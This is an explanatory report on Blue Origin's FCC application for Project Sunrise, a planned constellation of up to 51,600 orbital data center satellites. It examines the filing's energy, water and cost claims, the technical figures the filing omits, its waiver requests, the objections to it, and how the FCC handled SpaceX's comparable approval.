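# Blue Origin's Project Sunrise: the energy and water case for orbital data centers and the computing capacity it does not state

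## What Blue Origin proposed and the terms needed to judge it

Project Sunrise is a plan by the US spaceflight company Blue Origin to put up to 51,600 satellites into Earth orbit and run them as data centers. On March 19, 2026, the company asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses radio and satellite communications, for permission to launch and operate them. Blue Origin's *Application* (2026) argues that computing in orbit would ease the load that artificial intelligence (AI) data centers place on electricity grids and water supplies.

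How much Project Sunrise would ease that load depends on how much computing its satellites could do, which Blue Origin does not state. The company also does not give the electrical power of a satellite, which would let an outsider estimate its computing capacity. Anyone testing the energy and water argument therefore has to estimate that capacity from physics and competitors' disclosures.

The application is a legal text of about 13 pages. Blue Origin filed it with a Technical Annex, which covers orbits, operations and debris plans, and with Schedule S, the FCC's standard form for a satellite system's orbital and radio data.

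### Data centers in orbit

A data center on Earth is a building full of computers that store and process data for customers elsewhere. An orbital data center does the same work on one or more satellites powered by solar panels. Most communications satellites only relay data from one place to another. An orbital data center would receive a customer's request, such as a question for a chatbot, work out the answer on board, and send it back down. Pravin Pradeep, a consultant at Frost & Sullivan, described the change to Broadband Breakfast, in *Blue Origin Submits Satellite Application for Space-Based Data Centers* (2026), as a move from satellites that only connect people to satellites that form part of the cloud.

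Blue Origin is one of several companies planning orbital data centers. The Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that works on the sustainable use of space, listed nine firms with such plans in November 2026, five of them American, according to Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*. The largest plan belongs to SpaceX, which won FCC approval on November 25, 2026 for up to one million satellites. No other American applicant, Blue Origin included, had approval at that point. Companies have flown very little hardware by comparison. In 2025 the startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a chip common in data centers on the ground, and trained a language model on it.

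Blue Origin, founded by Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, is best known for its rockets. The small New Shepard flies to the edge of space and back. Blue Origin says its large New Glenn, which would launch Project Sunrise, can carry 70 metric tons into orbit. The company is also building lunar landers for NASA and a maneuverable spacecraft called Blue Ring that carries other people's equipment. It is now expanding into satellites of its own, and in October 2026 it committed $550 million to a satellite complex in Texas, according to SatNews' *Blue Origin Commits $550M to Texas Satellite Complex* (2026).

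Other customers want the same rocket. Google has booked a New Glenn flight for test satellites in Suncatcher, its own orbital computing project (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*). In December 2026, Amazon bought 120 more launches, starting in 2029, with room for 5,000 satellites of its broadband network (Neenan, 2026, *Amazon Locks in 120 More Launches with Blue Origin*). At that deal's average of about 42 satellites per rocket, Project Sunrise's 51,600 satellites would take about 1,240 launches. The actual number could be much higher or lower, because it depends on the satellites' size and weight, and Blue Origin has not settled their design.

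### The stated parameters

The technical description in the application is short enough to fit in a small table.

| Parameter | What Blue Origin states |
|---|---|
| Number of satellites | Up to 51,600 |
| Type of orbit | Circular, sun-synchronous |
| Altitude | 500 to 1,800 km |
| Inclination | 97 to 104 degrees |
| Satellites per orbital plane | About 300 to 1,000 |
| Customers' data | Laser links, through TeraWave and other networks |
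| Control signals | Ka-band radio: 18.8–19.3 GHz down to Earth, 28.6–29.1 GHz up |

An orbital plane is the flat surface on which an orbit lies. Satellites that share a plane and an altitude follow one another around the same ring. The full constellation would need about 52 planes with 1,000 satellites in each, or 172 planes with 300 in each. A ring at an altitude of 500 km is about 43,000 km around, so 1,000 evenly spaced satellites would be about 43 km apart, while 300 in a ring at 1,800 km would be about 170 km apart. A satellite would take roughly 95 minutes to orbit the Earth at the lowest altitude and a little over two hours at the highest.

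Blue Origin plans several hardware versions of the satellite, with at least three antenna variations among them, but the radio requirements are the same for all versions. The figure of 51,600 is the maximum number of satellites the company could launch under the license.

### Sun-synchronous and dawn-dusk orbits

Inclination is the angle between an orbit and the equator. At 0 degrees a satellite stays above the equator, and at 90 degrees it passes over both poles. Blue Origin proposes inclinations of 97 to 104 degrees, so its satellites would pass close to the poles and travel slightly against the Earth's rotation.

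That lean makes an orbit sun-synchronous, meaning that its plane keeps a nearly constant angle to the Sun all year. If the Earth were a perfect sphere, the plane would stay fixed relative to the stars as the Earth traveled around the Sun, so a plane that faced the Sun in January would be edge-on to it by April. But the Earth bulges at the equator, and the extra pull of the bulge slowly turns the plane. At the right inclination, the plane turns by just under one degree a day, or one full turn a year, which matches the Earth's motion around the Sun.

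The right inclination depends on altitude. For a circular orbit the usual approximation is

cos(i) ≈ −(a / 12,352 km)^3.5

where i is the inclination and a is the distance from the center of the Earth to the satellite. An altitude of 500 km gives 97.4 degrees, and 1,800 km gives 103.7 degrees. So the inclinations in the application carry no extra information about the design. They follow from the choice of altitudes and of sun-synchronous orbits.

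A sun-synchronous orbit keeps a fixed angle to the Sun, and that angle determines how much sunlight a satellite gets. People often use the term as if it meant constant sunlight, but a satellite in a sun-synchronous orbit that crosses the equator at noon and midnight, local time, passes behind the Earth on every orbit. The dawn-dusk orbit is more favorable because the satellite follows the line between day and night and is seldom in shadow. Smith describes such a satellite as crossing the equator at about 6:00 in the morning on one side of the Earth and 6:00 in the evening on the other.

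In its application, Blue Origin claims "near-constant solar power" for satellites in sun-synchronous orbits generally, but does not give crossing times or limit the constellation to dawn-dusk orbits. The claim therefore holds for only some of the orbits that the stated parameters allow.

### TeraWave and the path to the ground

Project Sunrise satellites would pass customers' data by laser to one another and to other satellite networks, which would carry it to the ground. The main network would be TeraWave, Blue Origin's planned communications constellation for businesses, data centers and governments.

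TeraWave does not exist yet either. Blue Origin announced it on January 21, 2026 and asked the FCC for permission in a separate application. The design has 5,408 satellites, 5,280 in low orbits and 128 higher up, and the company aims to start launching them in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Seeks FCC Authority for Orbital Data Center* (2026). If both constellations reached full size, there would be between nine and ten data center satellites for every TeraWave satellite.

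Whether that ratio would cause a bottleneck depends on the work. A language model's written answer contains little data relative to the computing needed to produce it, so thousands of such jobs could share a link. Moving large video files or training data to and from orbit would be harder. Blue Origin says TeraWave's upper layer is designed to carry up to 6 terabits per second by laser, but does not say in the Project Sunrise application how much traffic the data centers would create. The application also mentions "other mesh backhaul networks" without naming them, which leaves the company a way to operate early satellites before TeraWave is complete.

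### Why a laser network needs the FCC

The FCC's system for assigning frequencies covers radio waves, which US rules define as those below 3,000 GHz, according to New Space Economy's *FCC Regulation of Satellite Laser Communications* (2026). Laser links use much higher frequencies, such as about 193,000 GHz for the common wavelength of 1,550 nanometers. A satellite that communicated only by laser would not need radio spectrum.

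Project Sunrise needs one because of its control signals, which operators use to track each satellite, check its health and send it commands. Engineers call this telemetry, tracking and command. Blue Origin wants to use 500 megahertz in each direction for these signals in the Ka-band, a range of radio frequencies that many satellite networks use. It offers to operate on a "non-interference, unprotected basis", which means that its signals must not interfere with other users' signals and that it has no right to protection from theirs.

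The application is inconsistent about how often the radios would be on. One passage describes "no planned use of radio frequency transmissions under nominal operating conditions", but another says Blue Origin plans to use the same frequencies for control during routine operations. Blue Origin would need a license either way, because the satellites would use radio just after launch, in emergencies and when they leave orbit. SpaceX's system would also rely mainly on lasers, and SpaceX asked for the same uplink band on the same unprotected terms, as the FCC (2026) set out in its notice on SpaceX's application.

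The FCC's authority comes from the Communications Act of 1934, which bars anyone from transmitting by radio from the United States without an FCC license. Since 2004 the agency has also required applicants to disclose how they will limit orbital debris, reasoning that debris threatens the satellites that carry communications. It sets deadlines for launching a constellation so that a company cannot hold unused frequencies that others want. It may grant a license only if it finds that doing so serves the public interest, and Blue Origin makes its energy and water claims mainly to meet that test.

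A July 2026 case shows the limits of what the FCC will examine. Reflect Orbital wanted to launch a satellite with a large steerable mirror to shine sunlight onto the ground at night. Astronomers and more than 1,800 members of the public submitted comments, most of them about the mirror. In the FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2026), the agency's Space Bureau approved the satellite and found that the mirror was outside its authority, except where it affected radio interference or debris. The bureau wrote that its power to license a spacecraft's radios "does not inherently extend to all activities that a spacecraft conducts in space". The same reasoning would seem to apply to an orbital data center, because the FCC licenses a satellite's radio station and the computers are separate from it.

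### Power, energy and computing capacity

News reports about data centers often confuse power with energy. Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, and utilities bill for it in watt-hours. A data center that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 100 megawatt-hours every hour and 876,000 megawatt-hours in a year. The utility needs enough power plants and lines to meet peak power demand, while the fuel burned over a year depends on the energy used.

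IT power is the part of that power that reaches the computers. If 100 megawatts enter the building and 20 go to overhead (cooling, lighting and losses in the wiring), the IT power is 80 megawatts. Satellites have overhead too, because their radios, pumps and steering systems also run on electricity from the solar panels. A fair comparison between a data center on Earth and one in orbit uses the IT power of each.

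Computing capacity is a third quantity: how much calculation the machines can do. The most direct measure is operations per second, and it is linked to power by a simple relation:

operations per second = IT power in watts × operations per joule

The last term, operations per joule, measures how efficient the computers are. A joule is the energy of one watt over one second. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, a number format common in AI work, and draws up to 700 watts, which gives about 1.4 trillion operations per joule. The later B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations per second and draws up to 1,000 watts, or about 2.25 trillion operations per joule. The newer chip can do about 60% more computing with the same electricity. These are peak rates for the chips alone, and real systems achieve less, partly because memory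 and network equipment also need power.

So when a company does not name its chips, IT power gives only a rough idea of computing capacity. It is still the usual stand-in because efficiency varies much less between chips of similar age than total power varies between a single satellite and a large data center, so power explains most of the difference in capacity. Grids supply power, so it is also the natural measure for a claim about relieving them.

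Other stand-ins for computing capacity are less precise. Each of Google's test satellites should offer about as much computing as one data center rack, according to EconoTimes' *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch* (2026). A rack, or cabinet of computers, may draw 10 kilowatts when filled with ordinary servers, while one with 72 of Nvidia's recent AI chips draws around 120 kilowatts.

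The number of satellites is an even looser measure of computing capacity. If each Project Sunrise satellite supplied 1 kilowatt to its computers, all 51,600 together would have about 52 megawatts of IT power, less than many single data center buildings on Earth. At 100 kilowatts each, they would have more than 5 gigawatts, the output of about five large nuclear reactors. Either constellation would match the description Blue Origin gave the FCC.

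## What the application says about energy and water

Most of Blue Origin's energy and water claims are in Part II of the application, on pages 4 to 6, where the company argues that approving Project Sunrise would serve the public interest. The rest are in one paragraph on page 10, in a request to skip one of the FCC's licensing procedures. Part III, which describes the satellites' orbits and radios, does not mention power, water or cooling.

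The claims are brief. The word "water" appears in two sentences of the application and "carbon" in one.

| What Blue Origin claims | Place | Kind of claim | Support offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| "near-constant solar power" | Part II, p. 5 | Physical | The type of orbit |
| No "additional draw" on grids or water supplies | Part II, p. 5 | Physical | Solar power |
| "new sources of clean power" | Part II, p. 5 | Physical | Solar power |
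| Lower "marginal cost of compute capacity" | Part II, pp. 5–6 | Economic | Four reasons, no prices |
| "low-carbon compute" | Waiver request, p. 10 | Physical | Solar power |
| Less demand for land, water and electricity on Earth | Waiver request, p. 10 | Effect on Earth | None |

Blue Origin gives no figures in kilowatt-hours, liters of water or tons of carbon dioxide, and no prices for computing. The only dollar amounts in the application are for a bond that the FCC's rules require, which rises from $1 million to $5 million. All 15 footnotes cite FCC rules, FCC filings or court cases, and none supports a claim about energy, water or cost.

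### Why a radio license application discusses water

In Part II, Blue Origin argues that its license would serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", the legal test for any FCC license. The company describes a "critical infrastructure gap" in which demand for AI is growing faster than companies can build data centers on the ground, and says computers in orbit would help close it.

The paragraph on page 10 addresses a different test. The FCC normally considers rival applications for the same frequencies together, in a processing round. To skip that step, Blue Origin must show that special circumstances justify an exception and that the exception would serve the public interest better than the rule. Most of its argument is about radio. It says the control signals need little bandwidth, the satellites can switch frequencies, and other operators could still use the band. The energy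 and water paragraph comes at the end and addresses the public interest requirement.

That paragraph is only loosely related to the waiver. Any savings on Earth would come from running the satellites, which Blue Origin could also do after an ordinary processing round. A waiver would save time, and Blue Origin writes that a fast decision would let it "more quickly begin harnessing" sunlight in orbit. The waiver's benefit is therefore whatever Project Sunrise would save during the months gained. Readers can't calculate that from the application, which gives no launch date or estimate of the savings.

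The FCC may not need the environmental argument. In the Reflect Orbital case, it waived its table of frequency allocations because the waiver fitted its goals of using spectrum efficiently and encouraging new satellite technology. The FCC's *Applications Accepted for Filing* (2026), the notice that opened Blue Origin's application to comments in April, lists the orbits, frequencies and waivers but none of the energy, water or cost claims.

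The FCC's November approval of SpaceX's constellation suggests that the agency would not test those claims either. The FCC said it was not its role to judge the commercial viability of orbital data centers, according to Canales (2026), in *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit*. It also treated environmental effects as outside its jurisdiction, as Smith reported in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*.

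The American Astronomical Society (2026) told the FCC that it must weigh the "purported benefits" of Project Sunrise against the harm to astronomy and the public. In July, three advocacy groups, DarkSky International, Environment America and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, asked the FCC to stop licensing orbital data centers until it had studied the environmental effects of all the proposals together. In their *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), the groups call the applicants "conspicuously vague" about environmental impacts. They also point out that under FCC rules, licenses are presumed to need no environmental review, and applicants make the first judgment on whether theirs is an exception.

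### Sunlight, water and carbon

Blue Origin says near-constant sunlight would allow its satellites to provide "continuous baseload compute". In the electricity industry, baseload means the demand that is present day and night, and baseload power plants run around the clock to meet it. Blue Origin is therefore claiming that its computers would never have to stop for lack of power.

The application describes the solar power as "near-constant" and "always-on" in separate passages on page 5, and as "near-continuous" on page 10. The difference matters for a service sold as continuous, because even a short pass through the Earth's shadow cuts off solar power, and the satellite must then run on batteries or pause its work. The main text does not mention batteries, and the orbits it describes need not be dawn-dusk ones.

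Blue Origin says that Project Sunrise's computing would happen "without additional draw from terrestrial electrical grids or water supplies". The part about grids is plainly true of a satellite in orbit, since no power line reaches it. But the claim does not cover the factories that build the satellites, the rockets that launch them or the ground stations that handle their data. It would also still be true if data centers on Earth kept using as much electricity and water as before.

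Blue Origin's claim about water depends on radiative cooling, which means giving off heat as infrared light, but the main text never mentions cooling. A data center on the ground uses water directly, mostly by evaporating it to carry heat away from the computers, and indirectly, through the power plants that supply its electricity. Solar panels would spare a satellite the water used at power plants, but its computers would still need cooling because they turn electricity into heat just as computers on Earth do. SpaceX (2026) named "radiative cooling" next to solar energy in the opening paragraph of its March reply to objections against its own constellation.

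The carbon claims have a similar gap. Solar panels release no carbon dioxide while they operate, which is presumably what Blue Origin means by "clean power". "Low-carbon compute" is harder to interpret because Blue Origin does not say which emissions it counts or what it is comparing the computing with. A full count would include emissions from building, launching and replacing the satellites, and the first stage of New Glenn burns liquefied natural gas. The American Astronomical Society objected that the company had filed no formal environmental assessment of the launches and re-entries.

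The Technical Annex has no headings on power, cooling, water, carbon or cost, although it would be the natural place for the missing numbers. Its headings cover the design of the constellation, its frequencies and antenna beams, interference, debris and astronomy.

The American Astronomical Society says Blue Origin's filing describes satellites that would use radiative cooling and cross the equator at a nominal 06:00, which would make the orbits dawn-dusk. Neither detail is in the main text, so the society either took them from the annex or Schedule S or was mistaken. If the details are right, they explain how the satellites would shed heat and why they would get so much sun, but they give no figure for power or heat. The society describes the satellites as being of "unspecified but presumably very large size", and NASA complained of "limited technical detail" in a comment that DarkSky International,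 Environment America and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility quote.

### The cost claim

On pages 5 and 6, Blue Origin claims that orbital data centers "fundamentally lower the marginal cost of compute capacity" compared with those on Earth. It gives four reasons:

- the "built-in efficiencies" of solar-powered satellites
- sunlight that is always available
- no "land or displacement costs", which seems to mean the cost of buying a site and moving people or businesses off it
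- no "grid infrastructure disparities", apparently meaning that a satellite does not depend on the quality of a local power grid

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, which here could mean an hour of computing or a unit of capacity. An extra hour of computing on a satellite already in orbit costs little, because the sunlight is free. But Blue Origin refers to the marginal cost of *capacity*, and once the existing satellites are fully used, adding capacity means building and launching another one. None of the four reasons addresses that cost.

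In the next sentence, Blue Origin says that its New Glenn rocket will help make computing available "at price points that were previously unattainable". It does not give the price of a launch, a satellite or an hour of computing.

Canales reviewed four independent cost models and found that, as of November 2026, they put the cost of computing in orbit at about 1.5 to more than three times that of equal capacity on Earth. Canales used to work at Viasat, a satellite company that had asked the FCC to reject SpaceX's constellation, and the comparison comes from a briefing on SpaceX. The models cannot establish what Project Sunrise would cost because Blue Origin has not finished designing the satellites. Even so, they show that lower cost is not obvious, although Blue Origin presents it that way to the FCC.

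### Adding computing and moving it

In its application, Blue Origin makes two different promises about data centers on Earth. In Part II, it calls orbital data centers "a complement to terrestrial infrastructure" that will "expand total industry capacity", which means the satellites would add to what exists on the ground. On page 10, it says it will ease pressure on American communities by "shifting energy- and water-intensive compute away from terrestrial data centers", so the satellites would take over work otherwise done on the ground.

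To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose data centers on Earth would need 150 gigawatts in some future year if nobody put computers in orbit, and that orbital data centers then supply 10 gigawatts.

| What the 10 gigawatts in orbit do | Demand on Earth | Total computing, in gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| All add to computing on Earth | 150 | 160 |
| Half add, half replace | 145 | 155 |
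| All replace computing on Earth | 140 | 150 |

Both promises can be partly true at once, as in the middle row, but the same gigawatt cannot both expand the total and relieve the grid. Blue Origin claims both benefits without saying how much of the computing would go to each.

The phrase "reducing demand", also on page 10, could mean a reduction from today's level or from a forecast. If data centers on Earth need 100 gigawatts today, then even in the last row of the table demand rises by 40 gigawatts, and it falls only relative to the forecast. The difference would probably matter to a town worried about its water supply.

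In Part II, Blue Origin comes close to linking the two promises when it writes that the added capacity would help by "preserving terrestrial infrastructure for uses that cannot be replicated in space". That suggests some jobs would move to orbit and leave room on the ground for others. But if other jobs fill that room, the data centers on the ground will stay as busy as before. Blue Origin does not discuss this, and the page 10 paragraph does not refer back to Part II.

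Each promise suits the argument around it. Part II describes a shortage of computing, so a promise of more capacity is useful there. In the waiver request, Blue Origin needs to show a further public benefit, and it can offer relief for communities now that data centers have become politically controversial. The cost claim belongs with the promise of more capacity, because Blue Origin presents cheaper computing as a way to bring AI to more users in medicine, farming and education.

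### How news reports retold the claims

Most readers will have learned about Project Sunrise from the press, so their impression depends on which passage of the application a reporter picked. Data Centre Magazine's *Project Sunrise* follows Part II in describing orbital computing as "an extension of traditional data centres", so its readers would expect more data centers overall. AI Magazine's *Project Sunrise* quotes the sentence from page 10 about shifting computing away from Earth, which would lead its readers to expect relief for data centers on the ground.

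AI Magazine also reports that Blue Origin argues orbit has advantages over data centers on land, which face "extensive cooling requirements". That is a reasonable case for orbital computing, but Blue Origin does not make it in the main text. The magazine understates the company's claim about cost, reporting that orbital data centers "could" lower the marginal cost of computing, while Blue Origin states that they do.

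Blue Origin says there are "severe roadblocks" to building more data centers on the ground and that orbital data centers "can help break this bottleneck". That is a slightly more modest claim than the one Tom's Hardware reports, that the constellation would serve the public interest "by removing roadblocks" in the supply of AI and cloud services.

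## What the application leaves out and why the FCC could accept it

The main text of Blue Origin's application gives no mass, size or power for a satellite and does not name the computers on board, so reporters had no figures to test the company's claims with. The FCC still accepted the application for review on April 17, 2026. The agency's rules cover radio, orbits and debris rather than computing, and Blue Origin asked it to waive some of the requirements that do apply.

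### The missing figures

| Missing from the main text | Closest thing the main text offers |
|---|---|
| Mass of a satellite | New Glenn can carry 70 metric tons |
| Size of a satellite | None |
| Electrical power | "near-constant solar power" |
| Type and number of chips | None |
| Total computing capacity | Up to 51,600 satellites |
| Working life of a satellite | None |
| Number of launches | None |
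| Launch dates | The word "upcoming" |

The number of launches depends on two of the missing figures, a satellite's mass and its working life. If every New Glenn carried a full 70 tons, the constellation would take about 740 launches with one-ton satellites or about 7,400 with ten-ton satellites. If satellites lasted five years, Blue Origin would have to replace more than 10,000 a year to maintain a full constellation. For the claim about power grids, though, the most important missing figure is the power of a satellite.

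On page 12, Blue Origin explains some of the gaps by saying that the satellite design "is currently being matured". The company has settled the radio requirements, which the FCC licenses, for every planned version of the hardware, but not the design of the computing system.

An unfinished design is a believable explanation, since a company can't publish a power level it hasn't chosen. But Blue Origin could have given a range, as it did for the altitudes and the number of satellites in each plane. Even a range as wide as 20 to 200 kilowatts per satellite would have let readers estimate the minimum and maximum savings. If the design is unfinished, Blue Origin also can't yet know what its satellites will cost, which weakens its claim about cost.

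SpaceX's satellites, at least, have a published size of 70 to 75 meters, more than the wingspan of a Boeing 747 (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*).

Early news reports led with the figures Blue Origin did give. RTTNews' *Blue Origin Seeks Approval Satellite Orbital Data Center Network* (2026) opened with the number of satellites and the aim of easing pressure on energy and water. Broadband Breakfast reported the number of satellites and their altitudes. The missing detail drew coverage in May, after NASA complained to the FCC about it. SatNews (2026) described the proposal's "technical ambiguity" and predicted that Blue Origin would have to file more data.

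### What an applicant has to disclose

Section 25.114 of the FCC's rules specifies the contents of a satellite application. The applicant fills in Form 312, which identifies the company and the license it wants, and Schedule S, which for a constellation covers the number of satellites and their orbits, frequencies, antenna beams and signal strength. The applicant also attaches a written description of the system and its services, an analysis of radio interference, its public interest arguments and its plans for limiting debris.

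EchoStar's *Satellite Space Station Authorizations* (2025), a draft Schedule S for the satellite EchoStar 25, is a typical example. It lists the type of orbit, an expected life of 15 years, a one-sentence description, the frequency bands and whether the company will operate as a common carrier, a business that must offer its service to all customers on the same terms.

An engineer can use answers like these about a communications satellite's frequencies, beams and signal strength to estimate how much traffic it could carry. Project Sunrise satellites would use radio only for control, so an engineer could learn almost nothing about their computing capacity even from a fully completed Schedule S.

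An older version of section 25.114 of the FCC's rules required applicants to state each satellite's weight, dimensions and power budget, including the power available at the beginning and end of its life. The FCC dropped those items in the 2010s, when it streamlined its satellite rules. Under the old version, Blue Origin would have had to give a power figure or ask for another waiver.

The debris rules still make an applicant reveal part of a satellite's design indirectly. The applicant must estimate the chances that a satellite will hit a large object and that pieces surviving re-entry will hurt someone on the ground. It must also plan to remove each satellite from low orbit within five years of the end of its mission. All of this depends on the satellite's size, mass or materials. At 1,800 km, for example, the air is too thin to bring a satellite down soon enough, so the satellite must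 carry fuel for its descent, and a heavier satellite needs more fuel.

A complete debris plan would therefore give outsiders a good idea of the satellite's mass, from which they could roughly estimate its power. But Blue Origin has put off finishing that plan.

### The six rules Blue Origin wants waived

Under Section 25.112, the FCC will return an application that lacks required answers or information unless the applicant asks for a waiver. Blue Origin asked for a waiver of six rules.

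| Rule | Normal requirement | Blue Origin's reason | Effect of a waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.155(b) and 25.157(c) | The FCC considers rival applications together | Its radio use would not exclude others | Possibly a faster decision |
| 25.164 | Half the satellites in six years, the rest in nine | It seeks no priority, so it cannot hoard frequencies | No deadlines |
| 25.165 | A bond rising from $1 million to $5 million | Same as for deadlines | No financial penalty for delay |
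| 25.112(a) | A complete application | The design is unfinished | Review can go ahead despite gaps |
| 25.114(c) | Full technical data in Schedule S | Impracticable on the web form | A sample of orbits is enough |

Waiver requests like these are common. The FCC's April notice covers two other new satellite applications, from Intelsat and Astranis. Intelsat asked for waivers of five rules and Astranis of four, and both asked to skip the bond. Blue Origin's list is unusual because the company seeks the completeness waiver on the grounds that it has not finished designing the satellites.

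Blue Origin asks for a waiver "to the extent necessary", which avoids conceding that the application is incomplete. It says it has disclosed "design plans and certifications" for now and will revise its debris plan as the design matures. A certification is a formal statement that the system will comply with a rule. The FCC can hold a company to it later, but outsiders cannot check it in advance without the design.

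The FCC did not grant any of the waivers when it accepted the application. Its notice says that staff found the listed applications acceptable "upon initial review" and that the agency can still return any of them.

The Schedule S waiver is easier to defend, because entering the orbits of dozens of planes in a web form would be tedious, and Blue Origin supplied the lowest and highest orbits with some in between. But the missing data bears on the energy claim, because it would show at what local time the satellites in each plane cross the equator, and so which satellites would get nearly constant sunlight.

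Blue Origin supports its request to waive the processing round by citing FCC decisions going back to 2005 that waived it for systems that would not keep others out of a band. The American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to refuse this waiver until it has studied the combined interference the satellites would cause to radio telescopes.

### Deadlines and the bond

The waiver of the deployment deadlines has the most direct effect on the energy and water claims. Under the ordinary rule, Blue Origin would have to launch 25,800 satellites within six years of approval, or 4,300 a year. At the average of 42 satellites per rocket in Amazon's deal for New Glenn launches, that pace would take about 100 launches a year. With the waiver, Blue Origin could launch the first satellite whenever it liked, so any relief to grids or water supplies would have no binding date.

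Blue Origin's argument for the waiver is reasonable because the deadlines exist to prevent hoarding, and the company's license would not keep anyone else off the frequencies it uses. Blue Origin also cites a rulemaking the FCC opened in October 2025, *Space Modernization for the 21st Century*, in which the agency said it no longer needed the existing bond to prevent hoarding. The rulemaking was still a proposal when Blue Origin filed.

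The argument covers only frequencies, though. Orbits can also become crowded, and the American Astronomical Society calls sun-synchronous orbits "highly sought-after". A license for 51,600 unbuilt satellites could still complicate planning for other operators who want the same altitudes.

The bond would put little financial pressure on Blue Origin in any case. Its maximum of $5 million is about $97 per satellite and less than 1% of what the company has committed to its satellite complex in Texas.

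The FCC can also waive deployment deadlines. Amazon had until July 30, 2026 to deploy 1,616 satellites of its broadband network, Amazon Leo. The FCC waived that deadline but took away the network's spectrum priority until March 2028, according to *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment* (Stan, 2026). Project Sunrise would have no spectrum priority to lose, but the FCC could still reduce the number of satellites Blue Origin may launch, the usual penalty for a missed deadline.

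### The objections from NASA and astronomers

NASA's complaint was mainly about safety in orbit. According to *NASA objects to Blue Origin’s 51,600 satellites* (Forrester, 2026), the agency told the FCC that "the limited technical detail contained in the application" and the lack of a debris mitigation plan made it unclear whether Blue Origin's measures would be enough. NASA also warned that the "ambiguity of orbital parameters" could affect when it can launch its own missions.

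NASA did credit Blue Origin with some commitments, including sharing the satellites' positions and planned maneuvers and designing the satellites for disposal at the end of their missions. In the passages Forrester quotes, NASA asks for "early and sustained technical engagement" and does not ask the FCC to reject the application. NASA has made similar comments on other large constellations. It is also a Blue Origin customer, which makes its complaint hard to dismiss as rivalry.

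NASA says there is no debris plan, while Blue Origin writes of revising "our orbital debris mitigation plan". They seem to disagree because Blue Origin described what it intends to do without the analysis to back it up. According to the American Astronomical Society, Blue Origin proposes to dispose of all 51,600 satellites by letting them re-enter the atmosphere, and discusses how its collision avoidance system would work with other operators' systems. But the society found no formal Orbital Debris Assessment Report, where a company normally shows its calculations, and says the Technical Annex lacks the data needed to show that falling debris would meet the FCC's safety standard.

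That safety standard covers pieces that reach the ground with at least 15 joules of energy, about as much as a 1.5 kg weight gains by falling one meter. Whether a piece survives re-entry depends on its size, shape and material. The FCC limits the risk of injury or death to 1 in 10,000 for each satellite. If all 51,600 satellites were exactly at that limit, about five casualties would be expected. The society makes the same point more generally, saying the thresholds may not suit so many re-entries.

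The American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to deny the application, or at least to wait for an independently verified study of the constellation's effects on astronomy. The society opposes the project outright, so it has a reason to stress the gaps in the application. But NASA also complained about missing data, and Blue Origin says the design is unfinished.

Other groups objected on environmental grounds. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) filed comments on April 20, three days after the FCC's notice. SatNews reports that DarkSky International and the Center for Space Environmentalism also objected, and that the center called for a full environmental impact statement before any approval.

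Neither Forrester nor SatNews reports a reply from Blue Origin. SatNews says Blue Origin had earlier objected to SpaceX's constellation, but its account is unreliable on this point because it calls the constellation Starcloud, the name of a separate startup, instead of Starmind. The objection may have been Amazon's, since Broadband Breakfast reports that Amazon's satellite unit urged the FCC to reject SpaceX's plan.

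### How the FCC handled SpaceX's application

The FCC approved SpaceX's Starmind on November 25, 2026, in order DA 26-1273. The plan closely resembles Blue Origin's, including in the two radio bands it uses for control signals, so the order is the best available guide to how the agency might treat Project Sunrise.

The FCC granted part of SpaceX's request and deferred part, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital* (2026). SpaceX had described altitudes of 500 to 2,000 km, but the approval covers only 500 to 1,002 km. Within that range, SpaceX may use six combinations of altitude and inclination, as Smith reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*. More than half of the altitude range Blue Origin wants is above SpaceX's 1,002 km limit.

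The FCC also deferred SpaceX's request for an exemption that would let it dispose of some satellites by means other than re-entry, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. The agency has split decisions like this before. In January, the FCC (2026) brought the number of authorized second-generation Starlink satellites to 15,000 and deferred action on the rest. It could do the same for Blue Origin by approving the radio links and some of the orbits while it waits for a full debris plan.

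CircleID reports that SpaceX may use the two radio bands only for backup and emergency control, must coordinate with other satellite operators in those bands, and must stop transmitting immediately if it causes documented harmful interference. Blue Origin might have to change its plans under the same terms, because one passage of its application describes using radio for control during routine operations.

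SpaceX had argued, much as Blue Origin does, that computing in orbit could get around the limits on power, land and cooling that data centers face on Earth. EconoTimes reports that the FCC cited different benefits, saying the project could attract investment and support American leadership in AI. The FCC could accept benefits that broad without knowing how much electricity or water a satellite would save. Since the agency also declined to judge whether orbital data centers make commercial sense, missing figures on power and chips were unlikely to prevent approval.

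The deadlines the FCC set for SpaceX are stricter than Blue Origin would like but much more lenient than the agency's ordinary rule. SpaceX must have one satellite operating by November 2033, 10% of the constellation by November 2035, half by November 2038 and the rest by November 2040. The table applies the same schedule to Project Sunrise.

| Years after approval | Satellites due under the ordinary rule | Satellites due on SpaceX's schedule |
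|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25,800 | 0 |
| 7 | 25,800 | 1 |
| 9 | 51,600 | 5,160 |
| 12 | 51,600 | 25,800 |
| 14 | 51,600 | 51,600 |

On that schedule, Blue Origin could keep its license for almost nine years with a single satellite in orbit. If the FCC approved Project Sunrise in early 2027, the company would not have to launch a tenth of the constellation until early 2036. Communities short of power or water today could not count on relief before then, even if every satellite took over work from data centers on Earth.

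SpaceX must also report to the FCC twice a year on how many satellites it has deployed, how many communicated with Earth and how many it has removed from operation, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats* (2026). Those items do not include power or computing. If the FCC set the same terms for Blue Origin, the public could follow the number of satellites in orbit without learning how much computing they do.

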